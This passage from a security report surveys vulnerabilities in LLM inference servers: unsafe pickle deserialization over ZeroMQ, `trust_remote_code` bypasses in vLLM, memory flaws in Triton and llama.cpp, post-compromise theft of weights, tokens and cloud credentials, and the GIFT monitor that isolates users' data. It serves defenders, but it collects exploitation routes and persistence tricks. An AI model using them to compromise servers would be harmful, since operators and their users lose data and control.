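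Besides model data, the private region held pointers and the queue of messages between the backend's two parts. According to Wiz, an attacker could use these to run code, either by altering the pointers so that the backend reads or writes outside the region, or by forging internal messages that the backend would then process. The public account fully explains how an outsider could read and change the backend's memory. Wiz did not publish the details of how this leads to control of the server, so that claim rests on its word, though findings from the hacking contest Pwn2Own make it easy to believe.

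Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix on 4 August, in version 25.07 of both the server and the Python backend. Wiz reported no attacks in the wild. A reverse proxy that forwarded only inference requests would have blocked the chain as Wiz described it, because registering a memory region requires a separate route. Few clients outside the machine need shared memory, which is a good reason to allow only a short list of routes.

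### What other researchers found in Triton

The Pwn2Own contest pays researchers for working attacks on current products. In 2025 it added a category for AI software, with Triton among the targets. Its organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, published two advisories on Triton on 20 August 2025. Both credit Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang.

One flaw let a remote attacker write past the end of a buffer with a malformed internal message, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025). The other let an attacker read past the end of a data structure in the code that loads data from shared memory, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Neither required authentication. Both appear to involve the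 same internal mechanisms that Wiz had examined, and Wiz described forged messages as one of two routes to running code.

Each advisory states that an attacker who combines its flaw with other flaws can run code "in the context of root". This fits the evidence that Triton's public image runs as root by default. Root here normally means root in the container, not on the host. NVIDIA has fixed both flaws, and neither advisory mentions attacks outside the contest.

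Trail of Bits found two more flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, when a new employee practiced using the firm's tools on Triton. The employee ran Semgrep, a program that searches source code for risky patterns. It flagged several places where the amount of memory Triton reserved on the stack, a small area for a function's temporary data, depended on the incoming request.

A client could use up this memory by sending a request in many small chunks, which HTTP allows. Each chunk took 6 bytes to send and could make Triton reserve 16 bytes, so a request of about 3 MB used up about 8 MB, the usual size of a stack on Linux, and crashed the server. The problem had at first seemed theoretical because a normal request arrives in one piece and needs very little of this memory. The vulnerable code handled ordinary inference requests as well as administrative ones, so blocking the administrative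 routes would not have been enough.

Trail of Bits then tried to turn the crash into code execution, using a test program that sent many variations and recorded how the server failed, but a crash remains the only demonstrated effect. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.8, the same as the vLLM flaw that did lead to code execution. Trail of Bits calls code execution a realistic outcome and cites Wiz's work, but Wiz used different flaws, so its success is weak evidence about these two. NVIDIA fixed both in version 25.07 by allocating the memory on the heap and returning an error if there isn't enough. Trail of Bits reports no attacks using either flaw.

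### Why TGI's short record is weak evidence

TGI has had far fewer published flaws of this kind. Its main recent flaw, CVE-2026-0599, lets an outsider exhaust the server's resources but not run code. When TGI serves a model that accepts images, its router looks for image links in the prompt and downloads whatever they point to. Version 3.3.6 did not limit the download size and kept a second copy in memory, even for requests it would later reject as too long.

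OSV scores the flaw 7.5, based entirely on loss of availability. According to OSV, an attacker could crash the whole host because the default deployment has no memory limit. Version 3.3.7 fixes the flaw. OSV's entry doesn't mention any attacks. vLLM, which also downloads media from links, now limits each file to 256 MB by default.

TGI's Rust router is less prone to the memory errors that affected Triton, but that isn't enough to show that TGI is the safest of the three. Rust doesn't stop a program from downloading too much, as CVE-2026-0599 shows, and the Python model server behind the router depends on large libraries in other languages. vLLM is mostly Python too, and the overflow that made it exploitable was in a video decoder several layers down in its dependencies.

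The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people have looked. Pwn2Own offered prize money for hacking Triton, which is partly why Trail of Bits' new employee picked it. vLLM had a professional audit, which found the authentication bypass. At least one of the Trail of Bits flaws had been in Triton's code for more than five years, so during that time Triton was less safe than its published record suggested.

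TGI's record of reported vulnerabilities may well stay short, because Hugging Face has archived the project and advises against using it, so researchers have less reason to examine it.

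## How do internal ports and model files let attackers in?

An inference server also takes in data that never passes through its public routes. Its processes exchange messages, sometimes over a network, and at startup it loads files that somebody else wrote. An attacker who can reach an internal port or supply a model file may be able to run code in the server without sending it a prompt. An API key or a proxy in front of the public port doesn't stop either attack.

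### Why unpickling a message can run code

In each round, vLLM's engine core sends the GPU workers instructions on which requests to advance, which cache blocks to use and how to pick the next token. The server holds these instructions in memory as a nested Python object. To send the object to another process, the server has to turn it into bytes, and the recipient has to rebuild it from them (deserialization). If the model is spread over several machines, the bytes cross a network. Many inference servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ to send them.

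Servers also exchange KV caches. In disaggregated serving, one group of GPUs processes the prompts and sends the resulting caches to another group, which generates the answers. Several of the flaws below are in this newer feature.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for sending objects. JSON, the usual text format on the web, can only describe plain data such as numbers, text and lists. A pickle can describe almost any Python object because it contains instructions for rebuilding the object, including which functions to call. Python calls whichever functions the pickle names, so an attacker can run a command by sending a pickle that names a function for doing so.

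Python makes the call while it is still decoding the message, so checking the result afterwards can't prevent it. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, LMDeploy, another open-source inference server, checked that a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it.

ZeroMQ doesn't authenticate connections unless the developer sets that up. If a server unpickles data from an unauthenticated socket, anyone who can connect to that socket can run code with the rights of the server's process. This is much easier than the attack on vLLM's video decoder, because the attacker doesn't have to corrupt memory or guess an address.

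### How the mistake spread between projects

In 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, found the problem in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. The code used `recv_pyobj()`, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library that receives a message and unpickles it. Oligo then found nearly identical code in several inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The table shows how each project responded, according to Oligo and, for vLLM, the project's own advisory.

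| Project | Identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed; the new default engine doesn't have the flaw |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check of who sent the message (HMAC) |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
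| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None listed | No fix |

Oligo's evidence shows copying in only some of the projects, so its conclusion that copying explains every case goes too far. The evidence is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also traces Modular's code to vLLM and SGLang, but it doesn't show that Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM copied theirs. Two teams could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently, since the name `recv_pyobj()` doesn't indicate that it uses pickle and, as Oligo complains, documentation rarely warns about such functions.

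Some of these flaws affected few users. The flaw in Modular Max Serve applied only when the operator had turned on an experimental KV-cache option, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*.

The fixes also differ in strength. JSON and MessagePack can't carry instructions to call a function, unless developers add pickle back in as an extension. With HMAC, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code for each message, and the recipient rejects messages whose code is wrong. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an intruder in one process probably has it and could use it to attack the other processes.

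The pattern continued after Oligo's report. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* describes a flaw of this type in the `shm_broadcast.py` file of AITER, AMD's library for running models on its GPUs. vLLM's flaw was in a file with the same name and the same arrangement of sockets, so AMD's version is very probably another copy. In AITER, one message could run code on every connected worker at once.

SGLang had several more vulnerabilities. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, describes two that let an attacker run code without logging in, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060. According to Orca Security, the maintainers had not responded when the researchers published them. Version 0.5.10 later fixed both. Another followed in July 2026, in a backup feature that opened one more ZeroMQ socket without authentication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) gives it a score of 9.1.

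KTransformers, a project for running large models on modest hardware, has two CVE identifiers for what looks like much the same vulnerability. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* describes a scheduler that unpickles messages from any network interface, in versions up to 0.5.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes the same kind of scheduler socket in versions up to 0.6.3. *CVE-2026-26220*, from CVE Reports (2026), says that LightLLM would not start on localhost, the address that only programs on the same machine can reach, so its vulnerable port had to be exposed to a network.

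### Was vLLM right not to fix its old engine?

CVE-2025-30165 affects vLLM's old engine, V0, when it splits a model across several machines. The secondary machines connect to a socket on the primary machine and unpickle whatever it sends. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reproduces the vLLM project's reasons for not fixing this: V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, the project didn't expect many people to use this setup, and the fix would have been "fairly invasive". The project told users to keep such machines on a secure network.

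The first reason is a good one, because most users of a recent version already had the new engine, V1, which doesn't have this flaw, and rewriting the communication code of an engine that was due to be removed would have been a poor use of the developers' time. The project had declined to fix the flaw, but OSV lists version 0.10.0 as fixed, presumably because the project was removing the old engine by then. Users who needed V0 for a feature V1 lacked had no patched version to move to.

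The second is only an expectation, and the project gives no figures for it. Even if the setup is rare, its users run models that don't fit on one machine, so they have the most GPUs at risk.

Following the advice to use a secure network stops some attackers. A stranger on the internet can't normally connect to these machines or redirect the traffic between them, and OSV's score of 8.0 is for an attacker on a neighboring network who already has some access. But the advisory also describes an attacker who has taken over the primary machine and uses the flaw to take over the rest. A secure network doesn't prevent this, because the primary has to be able to send messages to the others. Blocking incoming connections on the secondary machines doesn't help either, because they open the connection themselves.

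If the primary machine runs the public API server, it is also where an outsider is most likely to get in. vLLM versions 0.8.3 to 0.9.2 contain both the V0 flaw and the vulnerable code for images and videos. If one of these versions ran a video model on the V0 engine, an attacker could in principle have used a malicious video to enter the primary machine and then spread to every machine that ran part of the model.

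The advice was also hard to follow correctly. vLLM uses PyTorch's functions for distributed computing, which open another port. An operator could give a private IP address for it, but PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and still listened on every network interface. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* reports that PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM added a workaround that tied the port to the chosen address. That entry concerns CVE-2025-47277, another case of vLLM unpickling data from a client, in code for transferring KV caches.

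The same problem can affect a server on one machine. According to the vLLM project, PyTorch may still listen on all interfaces, accepts connections from anywhere without checks, and has no authorization "for performance reasons". With Docker's default network settings, the port stays inside the container's own network, but neighboring containers may still reach it. The flag `--network=host` removes that separation.

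Flaws of this kind continued after the change of engine. The vulnerability tracker vuln.today lists a deserialization flaw with a score of 8.8 that vLLM fixed only in version 0.32.0, long after V1 had become the default. It affected servers that ran across several machines and had turned on a shared-memory cache setting that is off by default. Before the switch to V1, another flaw exposed servers on all network interfaces if they shared KV caches through the Mooncake system. Version 0.8.0 fixed it, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025).

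So the decision was defensible for the old engine alone. But it left unsafe code publicly available in one of the most popular projects in the field, and others were already copying that code.

### LMCache and llama.cpp in autumn 2026

LMCache is an add-on that stores KV caches so that servers such as vLLM can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the GPU workers connect to it through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run code by sending this server a single message, without logging in (CVE-2026-105192). According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the messages used the safer MessagePack format, but one type of content in them could be a pickle. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) adds that the server unpickled this content while reading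 the message, before checking what kind of message it was.

By default, the port accepts connections only from the same machine, so JFrog's score of 9.8 applies only if the operator has bound the server to an address that other machines can reach. Operators do this to share a cache between machines. LMCache's own Kubernetes example also had the server listening on every interface. The project's official images ran the process as root.

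No fix was available when JFrog published, but one was by 16 October, according to OffSeq. Version 0.5.6 removes pickle from these messages and accepts only a fixed list of data types. It also changes the example deployments to listen on localhost and runs the containers under an ordinary account, which suggests that LMCache, like vLLM, never needed root.

vuln.today's *Lmcache* (2026) also lists a route in LMCache versions up to 0.5.5 that accepted a Python script and ran it (CVE-2026-107204). A restriction was meant to stop these scripts from importing modules, but an attacker could get around it. A separate management server listened on all interfaces by default and showed anyone its environment variables, which often contain passwords and access tokens (CVE-2026-107206). An operator who had checked only that the ZeroMQ port was on localhost could easily have missed the management server.

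llama.cpp, a popular C++ program for running models, has an optional RPC (remote procedure call) server that lets one machine use another's GPU. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a client could ask this server to copy data into a tensor, the block of numbers that models compute with. If the destination tensor had no elements, the server skipped its check that the data would land inside the right area of memory, so the copy could overwrite other memory.

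The RPC server has no authentication, and it gives clients the addresses of its memory buffers, so an attacker didn't need a separate leak like the one in vLLM's error messages. VulnCheck disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-137567, on 26 November 2026, two days after the project released the fix in build b12658. Faisal gives its score as 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 under the newer CVSS version 4. People who run llama.cpp on a single machine and have never started the RPC server are not affected.

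llama.cpp had already called the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and told users never to run it on an open network. The warning is honest, but it may also have made the flaws in this component seem less urgent. Faisal reports that this was the third critical one in about five weeks. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes another from August, which remained because the fix for an earlier flaw had only rejected one kind of bad input. Somebody reported it, and the project's issue tracker closed the report automatically for inactivity.

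Replacing pickle would remove the easiest attack, but it would not be enough to make an internal port safe. A program that accepts messages from anyone who can connect must also handle every malformed message correctly, and C++ programs in particular often don't.

### How many ports are exposed, and how soon do attacks come?

Nobody seems to have published a good count of exposed internal ports on inference servers. Oligo searched the internet for the distinctive bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens and found "thousands" of sockets. This search finds any software that uses ZeroMQ, including software at banks, laboratories and many other organizations, and doesn't show whether that software unpickles messages. Oligo states that some sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers, but not how many. Vulnerable servers could be a small part of the total.

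A better count exists for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to models running elsewhere. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that researchers at Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the public internet, and that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. This shows that many operators of AI software leave the defaults in place, though putting a gateway on the internet on purpose is different from exposing an internal port by accident.

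The best-documented attack on an inference server targeted LMDeploy. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, was in the function that downloads images for a prompt. The function accepted any address, including internal ones, so an outsider could make the server fetch data from private systems (server-side request forgery). Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up a honeypot, which is a deliberately vulnerable server meant to attract attackers. The first attempt to exploit the flaw came at 03:35 UTC on 22 April 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory in its public database, even though no attack code was public.

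The Hacker News (2026) reported this as exploitation within 13 hours of disclosure, but the LMDeploy project had published the advisory in its own repository on 18 April at 15:09, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig set up its honeypot only after the advisory came out, and a single honeypot can't show when attacks began elsewhere. An operator who waits for a monthly maintenance window to patch would be too late under either timeline.

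This flaw was in the handling of ordinary requests and gave access to data, not code execution, but it shows a weakness in relying on localhost. When a server fetches an address for an attacker, the connection comes from the server's own machine, so it can reach web services that only listen there. A ZeroMQ socket would be harder to attack this way because it expects a different kind of message.

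The reports on the LMCache and llama.cpp flaws mention no attacks. According to vuln.today, FIRST's scoring system gave CVE-2026-105192 only a 0.7% chance of being exploited within 30 days, though its severity score is 9.8. That low estimate is plausible because most installations don't expose the port. But The Hacker News notes that JFrog gave operators no way to tell whether an attacker had already broken in, so some break-ins could have gone unnoticed.

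### What `trust_remote_code` permits

An attacker who uses a malicious model file doesn't need an open port, because the operator loads the file onto the server. A model's repository on Hugging Face contains the weights, a configuration file and sometimes Python files. vLLM relies on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which includes the code for well-known model types. A developer who creates a new type can put its code in the repository, and the `auto_map` entry in the configuration file specifies which Python class to load from it.

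Python loads a class by running the file that defines it. The `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default, allows this for files downloaded with a model. When it is on, such a file can do anything the server's process can do. It also allows any code the author uploads later to run, unless the operator pins the download to one version. TGI has a setting of the same name.

With the setting off, a repository should supply only data, so that somebody can try out a stranger's model in reasonable safety. (The weights need some care too. PyTorch's traditional weight files are pickles, which is why Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors that holds only numbers and labels.)

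A model for Triton's Python backend is a Python program, so loading it runs its author's code. NVIDIA warns operators that model repositories can contain executable code and advises them to let only trusted people add or change models. Write access to the model repository therefore amounts to permission to run code on the server. An operator who lets a whole department upload models to a shared folder gives the whole department that permission.

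### How vLLM ran code that users had refused

Several versions of vLLM ran Python code from a repository even though `trust_remote_code` was off. The first flaw, CVE-2025-66448, was in the configuration code for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron vision-language models. That code read the `auto_map` entry and loaded the class it named without checking the user's setting. The entry could point to another repository, so a model that looked harmless could load code from there. Version 0.11.1 fixed this.

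The more general code that works out which class a model needs had the same fault. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) lists versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 as affected. The attacker's code ran at startup, before the server accepted any requests. The code could also come from a local directory, so anyone who could write to a company's model folder could exploit the flaw.

The next flaw, CVE-2026-27893, was more blatant. In two of vLLM's model files, a developer had hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` in the code that loads parts of the model. According to NVD, this overrode even an explicit refusal on the command line, and it lasted until version 0.18.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a hardcoded setting in the files for NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5. This looks like the same flaw under a second number, so the series probably has one fewer flaw than it has identifiers.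 Red Hat scores it 8.8, slightly below the usual 9.8, because someone has to load the malicious model first.

CVE-2026-41523 arose because vLLM used an `assert` statement to check a model's activation function, a small mathematical step inside the network. Python normally stops with an error when an asserted condition is false, but its optimized mode skips all `assert` statements to save time, including this security check. NVD reports that, before version 0.22.0, a malicious model could then run code. Few people are likely to run vLLM in this mode. NVD's phrase "any unauthenticated attacker" also makes the flaw sound easier to exploit than it was, since here too the operator had to load the attacker's model.

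### Why the fault kept coming back

Each part of vLLM has to pass on the user's `trust_remote_code` setting whenever it loads something. If one function doesn't check the setting, or passes on `True`, a user's refusal to trust remote code has no effect there. vLLM supports many models, each with its own file, and many of these files come from outside contributors. A model that handles images often loads its image component separately, which adds another place where the setting can be mishandled.

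A contributor also has a reason to hardcode `True`. If the image component comes with its own Python code, the model won't load without permission to run it, and hardcoding that permission makes the model work for everyone. The usual tests won't catch this, because they check only whether the model loads and gives sensible answers.

The dates suggest that contributors repeated the mistake after the project had fixed an earlier case. NVD published CVE-2026-22807 on 21 January 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 at the end of that month, so the hardcoded `True` in the model's file probably entered vLLM after the earlier fix. The project had the same problem with memory addresses in error messages.

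A sturdier design would send every attempt to load repository code through one function that reads the user's setting, so that individual model files couldn't override it. The project could also test this by loading a repository that contains a harmless program while `trust_remote_code` is off, and failing the test if the program runs. It would have to repeat the test in Python's optimized mode, which removes `assert` statements, to catch any check that relies on one. The drawback is that models such as Kimi K2.5 would stop loading for users who had left the setting off, and some would report it as a bug.

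## What can an attacker do inside the container, and what does root add?

An attacker whose code runs in the server process can steal most of what is valuable there without becoming root or leaving the container. The server needs access to the model weights, the users' text and various access tokens, and the attacker's code runs with the same permissions. Root mainly lets the attacker alter the installed software, and it makes some container escapes more damaging.

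### Weights, text and access tokens

The model's weights are in GPU memory and usually also on disk, in a cache that the operator has mounted in the container. Copying the files from disk is easier than reading the weights from GPU memory. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model in about two minutes. The theft doesn't matter if anyone can download the model, but a company that trained its own could lose its main asset.

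An intruder in the API server can record every prompt and answer that passes through it. The intruder can also run other programs, such as cryptocurrency miners, on all the attached GPUs.

vLLM's Docker commands put a Hugging Face access token in an environment variable, which other processes under the same account can read. They also mount the Hugging Face directory from the operator's home directory, where Hugging Face's login command stores its token by default. So leaving out the variable may not keep the token away from an intruder. If the token allows uploads, the attacker can add malicious code to the company's own models.

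Attackers look for such tokens. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI tools, RAGFlow and Kestra. The attackers wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power. Cyber Security News reports that in the LiteLLM case, their first program searched the environment of the container's main process for keys, passwords and database details. They probably got in through a chain of vulnerabilities that included CVE-2026-48710, the flaw in Starlette, a framework that vLLM also uses.

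eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports credential theft and cryptomining on Wiz's honeypots too. Criminals trade stolen LLM credentials, and some victims have run up cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, according to Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). None of this evidence comes from a break-in at vLLM, TGI or Triton. A gateway is also a richer target for this kind of theft, because it has keys to many paid services, while a server that runs its own model may have only one or two.

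### The cluster and the internal network

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods and by default gives each pod an access token for the cluster, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. An inference server rarely needs this access, and an operator can turn the default off. The cluster revokes the token about a minute after the pod shuts down, even if an attacker has copied it, whereas a stolen Hugging Face token may keep working until someone revokes it.

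Cloud credentials can be more valuable to an attacker. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on LMDeploy in which the first request tried to fetch credentials from the AWS metadata service. Over eight minutes, the attacker also looked for Redis, MySQL and an administration page on the same machine. Sysdig says GPU machines typically have broad cloud permissions, including access to stored models and training data, but gives no figures.

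Amazon's metadata service can require a session token, which would have stopped this attack because the LMDeploy flaw didn't let an attacker send the kind of request that obtains one. An attacker who can run code inside the server can send any request, including that one. An operator can still block this attacker by limiting the service's replies to one network hop, so that they don't reach a container with its own network. This doesn't work if the container runs with `--network=host`. Credential theft is also hard to spot because, as Microsoft points out in another post, inference containers have legitimate reasons to request these credentials.

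If vLLM runs on several machines, the traffic between them is unencrypted. vLLM can use Ray, a system for running Python programs across machines, and treats every machine in the Ray cluster as equally trusted. Anyone who can connect to the cluster can run code on all of its machines, so one compromised worker may be enough to take over the rest. With Ray, vLLM also copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers, so an operator who wants only the API server to have a password has to list it as an exception.

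### Why one container has many users' data

Operators could run a separate server in a separate container for each customer, but each server would need its own copy of the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, ten customers would need 1,400 GB of GPU memory instead of 140 GB. Sharing a server is also faster because the GPU can read the weights once per round and use them for every request in the batch, so adding a user to a small batch adds little time.

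All these users are therefore on the same side of the container's boundary. The server separates them by recording which cache blocks belong to which request. A bug can break that separation without any attacker. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug showed some users other people's chat titles (Shi, Wang and colleagues, *Here is a GIFT*, 2026).

Requiring users to log in doesn't separate their data. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested a single instance of llama-server, llama.cpp's web server, with two clients that had each logged in. One client could restore prompt state that the server had saved for the other, because the server didn't check who owned it. vLLM has a similar weakness with images. If two clients label different images with the same identifier, the second client may get an answer based on the first client's image.

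Users can also learn about each other from response times. The server answers sooner when it can reuse cached blocks from an earlier prompt with the same opening, so an attacker can test a guess at the beginning of someone's prompt by sending it and measuring the delay. The vLLM project cites research in which this test was almost perfectly reliable with openings of only eight tokens.

vLLM's remedy is a secret "salt" for each user or customer, which restricts reuse to requests with the same salt. It is off by default, and it has a price. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that separating users' caches delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and by 8.3% to 38.9% with the 70-billion version. A salt is worth this cost when strangers share a server, but it does nothing against an intruder in the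 server process, who can read the prompts directly.

### How a compromised vLLM misused trusted GPU code

Shi and colleagues built GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking), published in August 2026, to keep each user's data separate from other users' data even when an attacker controls the serving software. They first showed that protecting the GPU's code is not enough.

They entered vLLM through CVE-2025-24357, a flaw in versions before 0.8.0 that let a malicious model file run code. They then changed how vLLM looked up cache blocks, so it gave the GPU the first user's blocks for every request. The GPU programs were unmodified and used whichever blocks vLLM supplied. This is another confused deputy problem, like the one in Triton's shared-memory feature. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their name, both got a reply addressed to Alice.

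An intruder in an ordinary vLLM server wouldn't need this attack, because the prompts are already in the server's memory as readable text. The attack would matter if an operator encrypted all text outside the GPU and allowed only approved GPU programs to run. The intruder could still have the GPU mix Alice's data into Bob's answer, and then read the answer as Bob.

### How GIFT tracks the owner of each piece of data

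GIFT moves control of the GPUs from the serving software to a monitor, a small trusted program in a separate virtual machine. Each user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. vLLM schedules the encrypted requests but cannot read them, and it sends the monitor a request to run each GPU program. The monitor decrypts the tokens, runs the program if it is on the approved list, and encrypts the result before returning it.

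The monitor also records whether each region of GPU memory belongs to one user or to the model itself. Every approved GPU program has a rule for how ownership passes from its inputs to its outputs. Before running a program, the monitor applies this rule and refuses the request if it would combine two users' data.

In the attack above, the monitor would block vLLM from computing Bob's answer from Alice's cache blocks. If vLLM instead ran a whole computation on Alice's data and sent the result to Bob, the monitor would encrypt it with Alice's key, so Bob couldn't read it. The monitor also blocks reads of memory with no recorded owner, which protects text left over from finished requests.

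This kind of tracking is usually slow. An earlier system that added checks to the GPU programs made them 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT saves most of the work by recording one owner for a whole row of numbers or a whole cache block. In the paper's example, a GPU program adds a list of model parameters to each of *B* rows of *H* numbers. Tracking every number through the program's seven relevant instructions takes 7 × *B* × *H* operations, while GIFT needs 2 × *B* + 1. With 32 rows of 4,096 numbers, that is 65 operations instead of 917,504.

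The rules can be this simple because GPU programs for LLMs have few branches, so developers can work out in advance where the data goes. Shi and colleagues wrote the rules partly by hand and checked them with KLEE, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program. The monitor applies the rules on the CPU while the GPU finishes earlier work, which hides most of the delay. It also controls the order in which GPU programs run, so one can't overwrite a cache block while another reads it.

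### What GIFT costs and what it leaves out

Shi and colleagues tested GIFT with vLLM and DistServe, a research system that processes prompts and generates answers on separate GPUs. The models had 13 to 72 billion parameters, and the workloads were chats, programming tasks and summaries of long texts. A second version, GIFT-CC, also protects the data from the operator of the host. It uses processors and GPUs that support confidential computing, in which the hardware shields memory from the host's software. The table gives the largest loss of throughput compared with the unmodified software.

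| Version and hardware | vLLM | DistServe |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT on a machine with eight A800 GPUs | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC on a machine with one H100 GPU | 3.2% | 6.7% |

With speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens at once and then checks them, the loss for GIFT-CC rose to 10.7%. Most of that loss came from NVIDIA's encryption of traffic between the processor and GPU, since GIFT-CC was at most 2.1% slower than the same software with confidential computing on. GIFT used at most 1.24 extra processor cores and 130 MB of extra memory.

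This overhead is low, but it probably doesn't include the effect of losing cache reuse between users. GIFT adds random padding to each token before encrypting it, so identical prompts from two users no longer match, and vLLM can't reuse one user's cached work for the other. The paper doesn't list this reuse among the features enabled for its tests. For a service whose users all share a long set of instructions, losing it could easily add more overhead than the tracking does.

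GIFT doesn't address timing attacks or attempts to overload the server, and it doesn't guarantee correct answers, so an intruder could still sabotage them. It also assumes that the software outside the GPU never needs to read the text. Shi and colleagues treat exceptions as a future possibility, but vLLM already reads the text for some features, such as stopping at a phrase the user has chosen. Developers would have to move such features into the monitor and write a rule for every new type of GPU program. The existing library covers 29 types.

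Shi and colleagues demonstrated their attack on ordinary vLLM but report no attempts to break GIFT, so they support its security by argument alone. They also say CUDA has had no public CVEs in a decade, which is too reassuring because NVIDIA regularly fixes flaws in the GPU driver that the monitor has to trust. Still, the monitor has only about 5,600 lines of code and offers 32 functions to the serving software. An intruder in vLLM would have to get through those functions to reach the driver, whereas today the intruder can send it commands directly.

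### Root and an ordinary account compared

Most operators have nothing like GIFT, and many run the server as root because the standard images do. The table compares what an intruder can do as root and as a non-root user under Docker's default restrictions.

| Action | Ordinary account | Root |
|---|---|---|
| Steal weights, prompts and answers | Yes | Yes |
| Read the server's access tokens | Yes | Yes |
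| Use the attached GPUs and send commands to their driver | Yes | Yes |
| Connect to internal services | Yes | Yes, and forge network packets |
| Change the installed software | Normally not | Yes |
| Plant code in a writable cache | Yes | Yes |
| Use kernel functions that require a capability | No | Some |
| Change the host's system files after an escape through the file system | Normally not | Yes, unless Docker remaps user IDs |
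| Control the host after taking over its kernel | Yes | Yes |

An attacker usually doesn't need root to steal weights and prompts, because the server's own account must be able to read them. Reading the cluster token doesn't usually require root either. If all of a pod's containers run under the same specified ordinary account, Kubernetes makes that account the owner of the token file, according to Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*. Shriki describes a chain of flaws in LiteLLM that led to code execution as root and then to stolen cloud credentials. Stealing the credentials probably didn't require root, since a metadata service normally answers any process that can connect to it.

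**Installed software.** An attacker with root can replace vLLM's code or any library it loads. They can also add a single file to the installed Python packages that runs their code whenever any Python program starts. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a malicious release of LiteLLM, version 1.82.8, used such a file. An ordinary account usually can't write to the directories where this software is installed. These changes disappear when the operator replaces the container with a fresh one from the original image.

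**Persistence.** An attacker's code survives the container's replacement only if it is stored outside the container's own file system, such as in a persistent volume that holds vLLM's compilation cache. vLLM warns that it doesn't check cached files for tampering and that some of them can run code when loaded. The server has to write to this cache, so an attacker using the server's ordinary account can plant code there without root. After a break-in, an operator should delete the cache along with the container. If several servers share the cache, all of them need checking.

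**Capabilities.** Under Docker's defaults, root can send forged packets, which may let it impersonate a neighboring container. Root can also create a device file for a GPU that the operator didn't attach, but the kernel blocks attempts to open it. Root's advantage over an ordinary account grows when the operator adds capabilities. In the privileged container that vLLM suggests for Intel GPUs, root can take over the host directly, while an intruder with an ordinary account would first have to become root.

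Root and an ordinary account can attack much of the same kernel code, because both face the same seccomp filter and GPU driver. Root can also reach some functions that require a capability. On many Linux systems, an ordinary account can get around this requirement by creating a user namespace, in which it counts as root and has capabilities that apply only there. This exposes more kernel code, some of which has had serious flaws. Docker's seccomp filter prevents an ordinary account from creating the namespace, but vLLM's command for AMD GPUs includes a flag that turns the filter off. An operator who keeps that flag loses part of the benefit of switching to an ordinary account.

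If an attacker later escapes the container, the account they held inside it matters most when the flaw exposes the host's files but doesn't give control of its kernel. Root can then normally overwrite the host's system files, while an ordinary account gets only the access its user ID has on the host. If the attacker takes over the kernel, for instance through the GPU driver, the account no longer matters.

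The container's user ID also affects which host files an intruder can reach after escaping. NVIDIA's non-root account for Triton has the ID 1000, which many Linux distributions also give to the first user account on a machine. An intruder who escaped with that ID could read and change that user's files. vLLM's non-root account has the ID 2000, which is less likely to belong to anyone on the host, but the account is also in group 0, the root group. Membership gives access to any host files that the root group may read or write, though it doesn't grant root's capabilities.

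## How has the NVIDIA Container Toolkit let containers reach the host?

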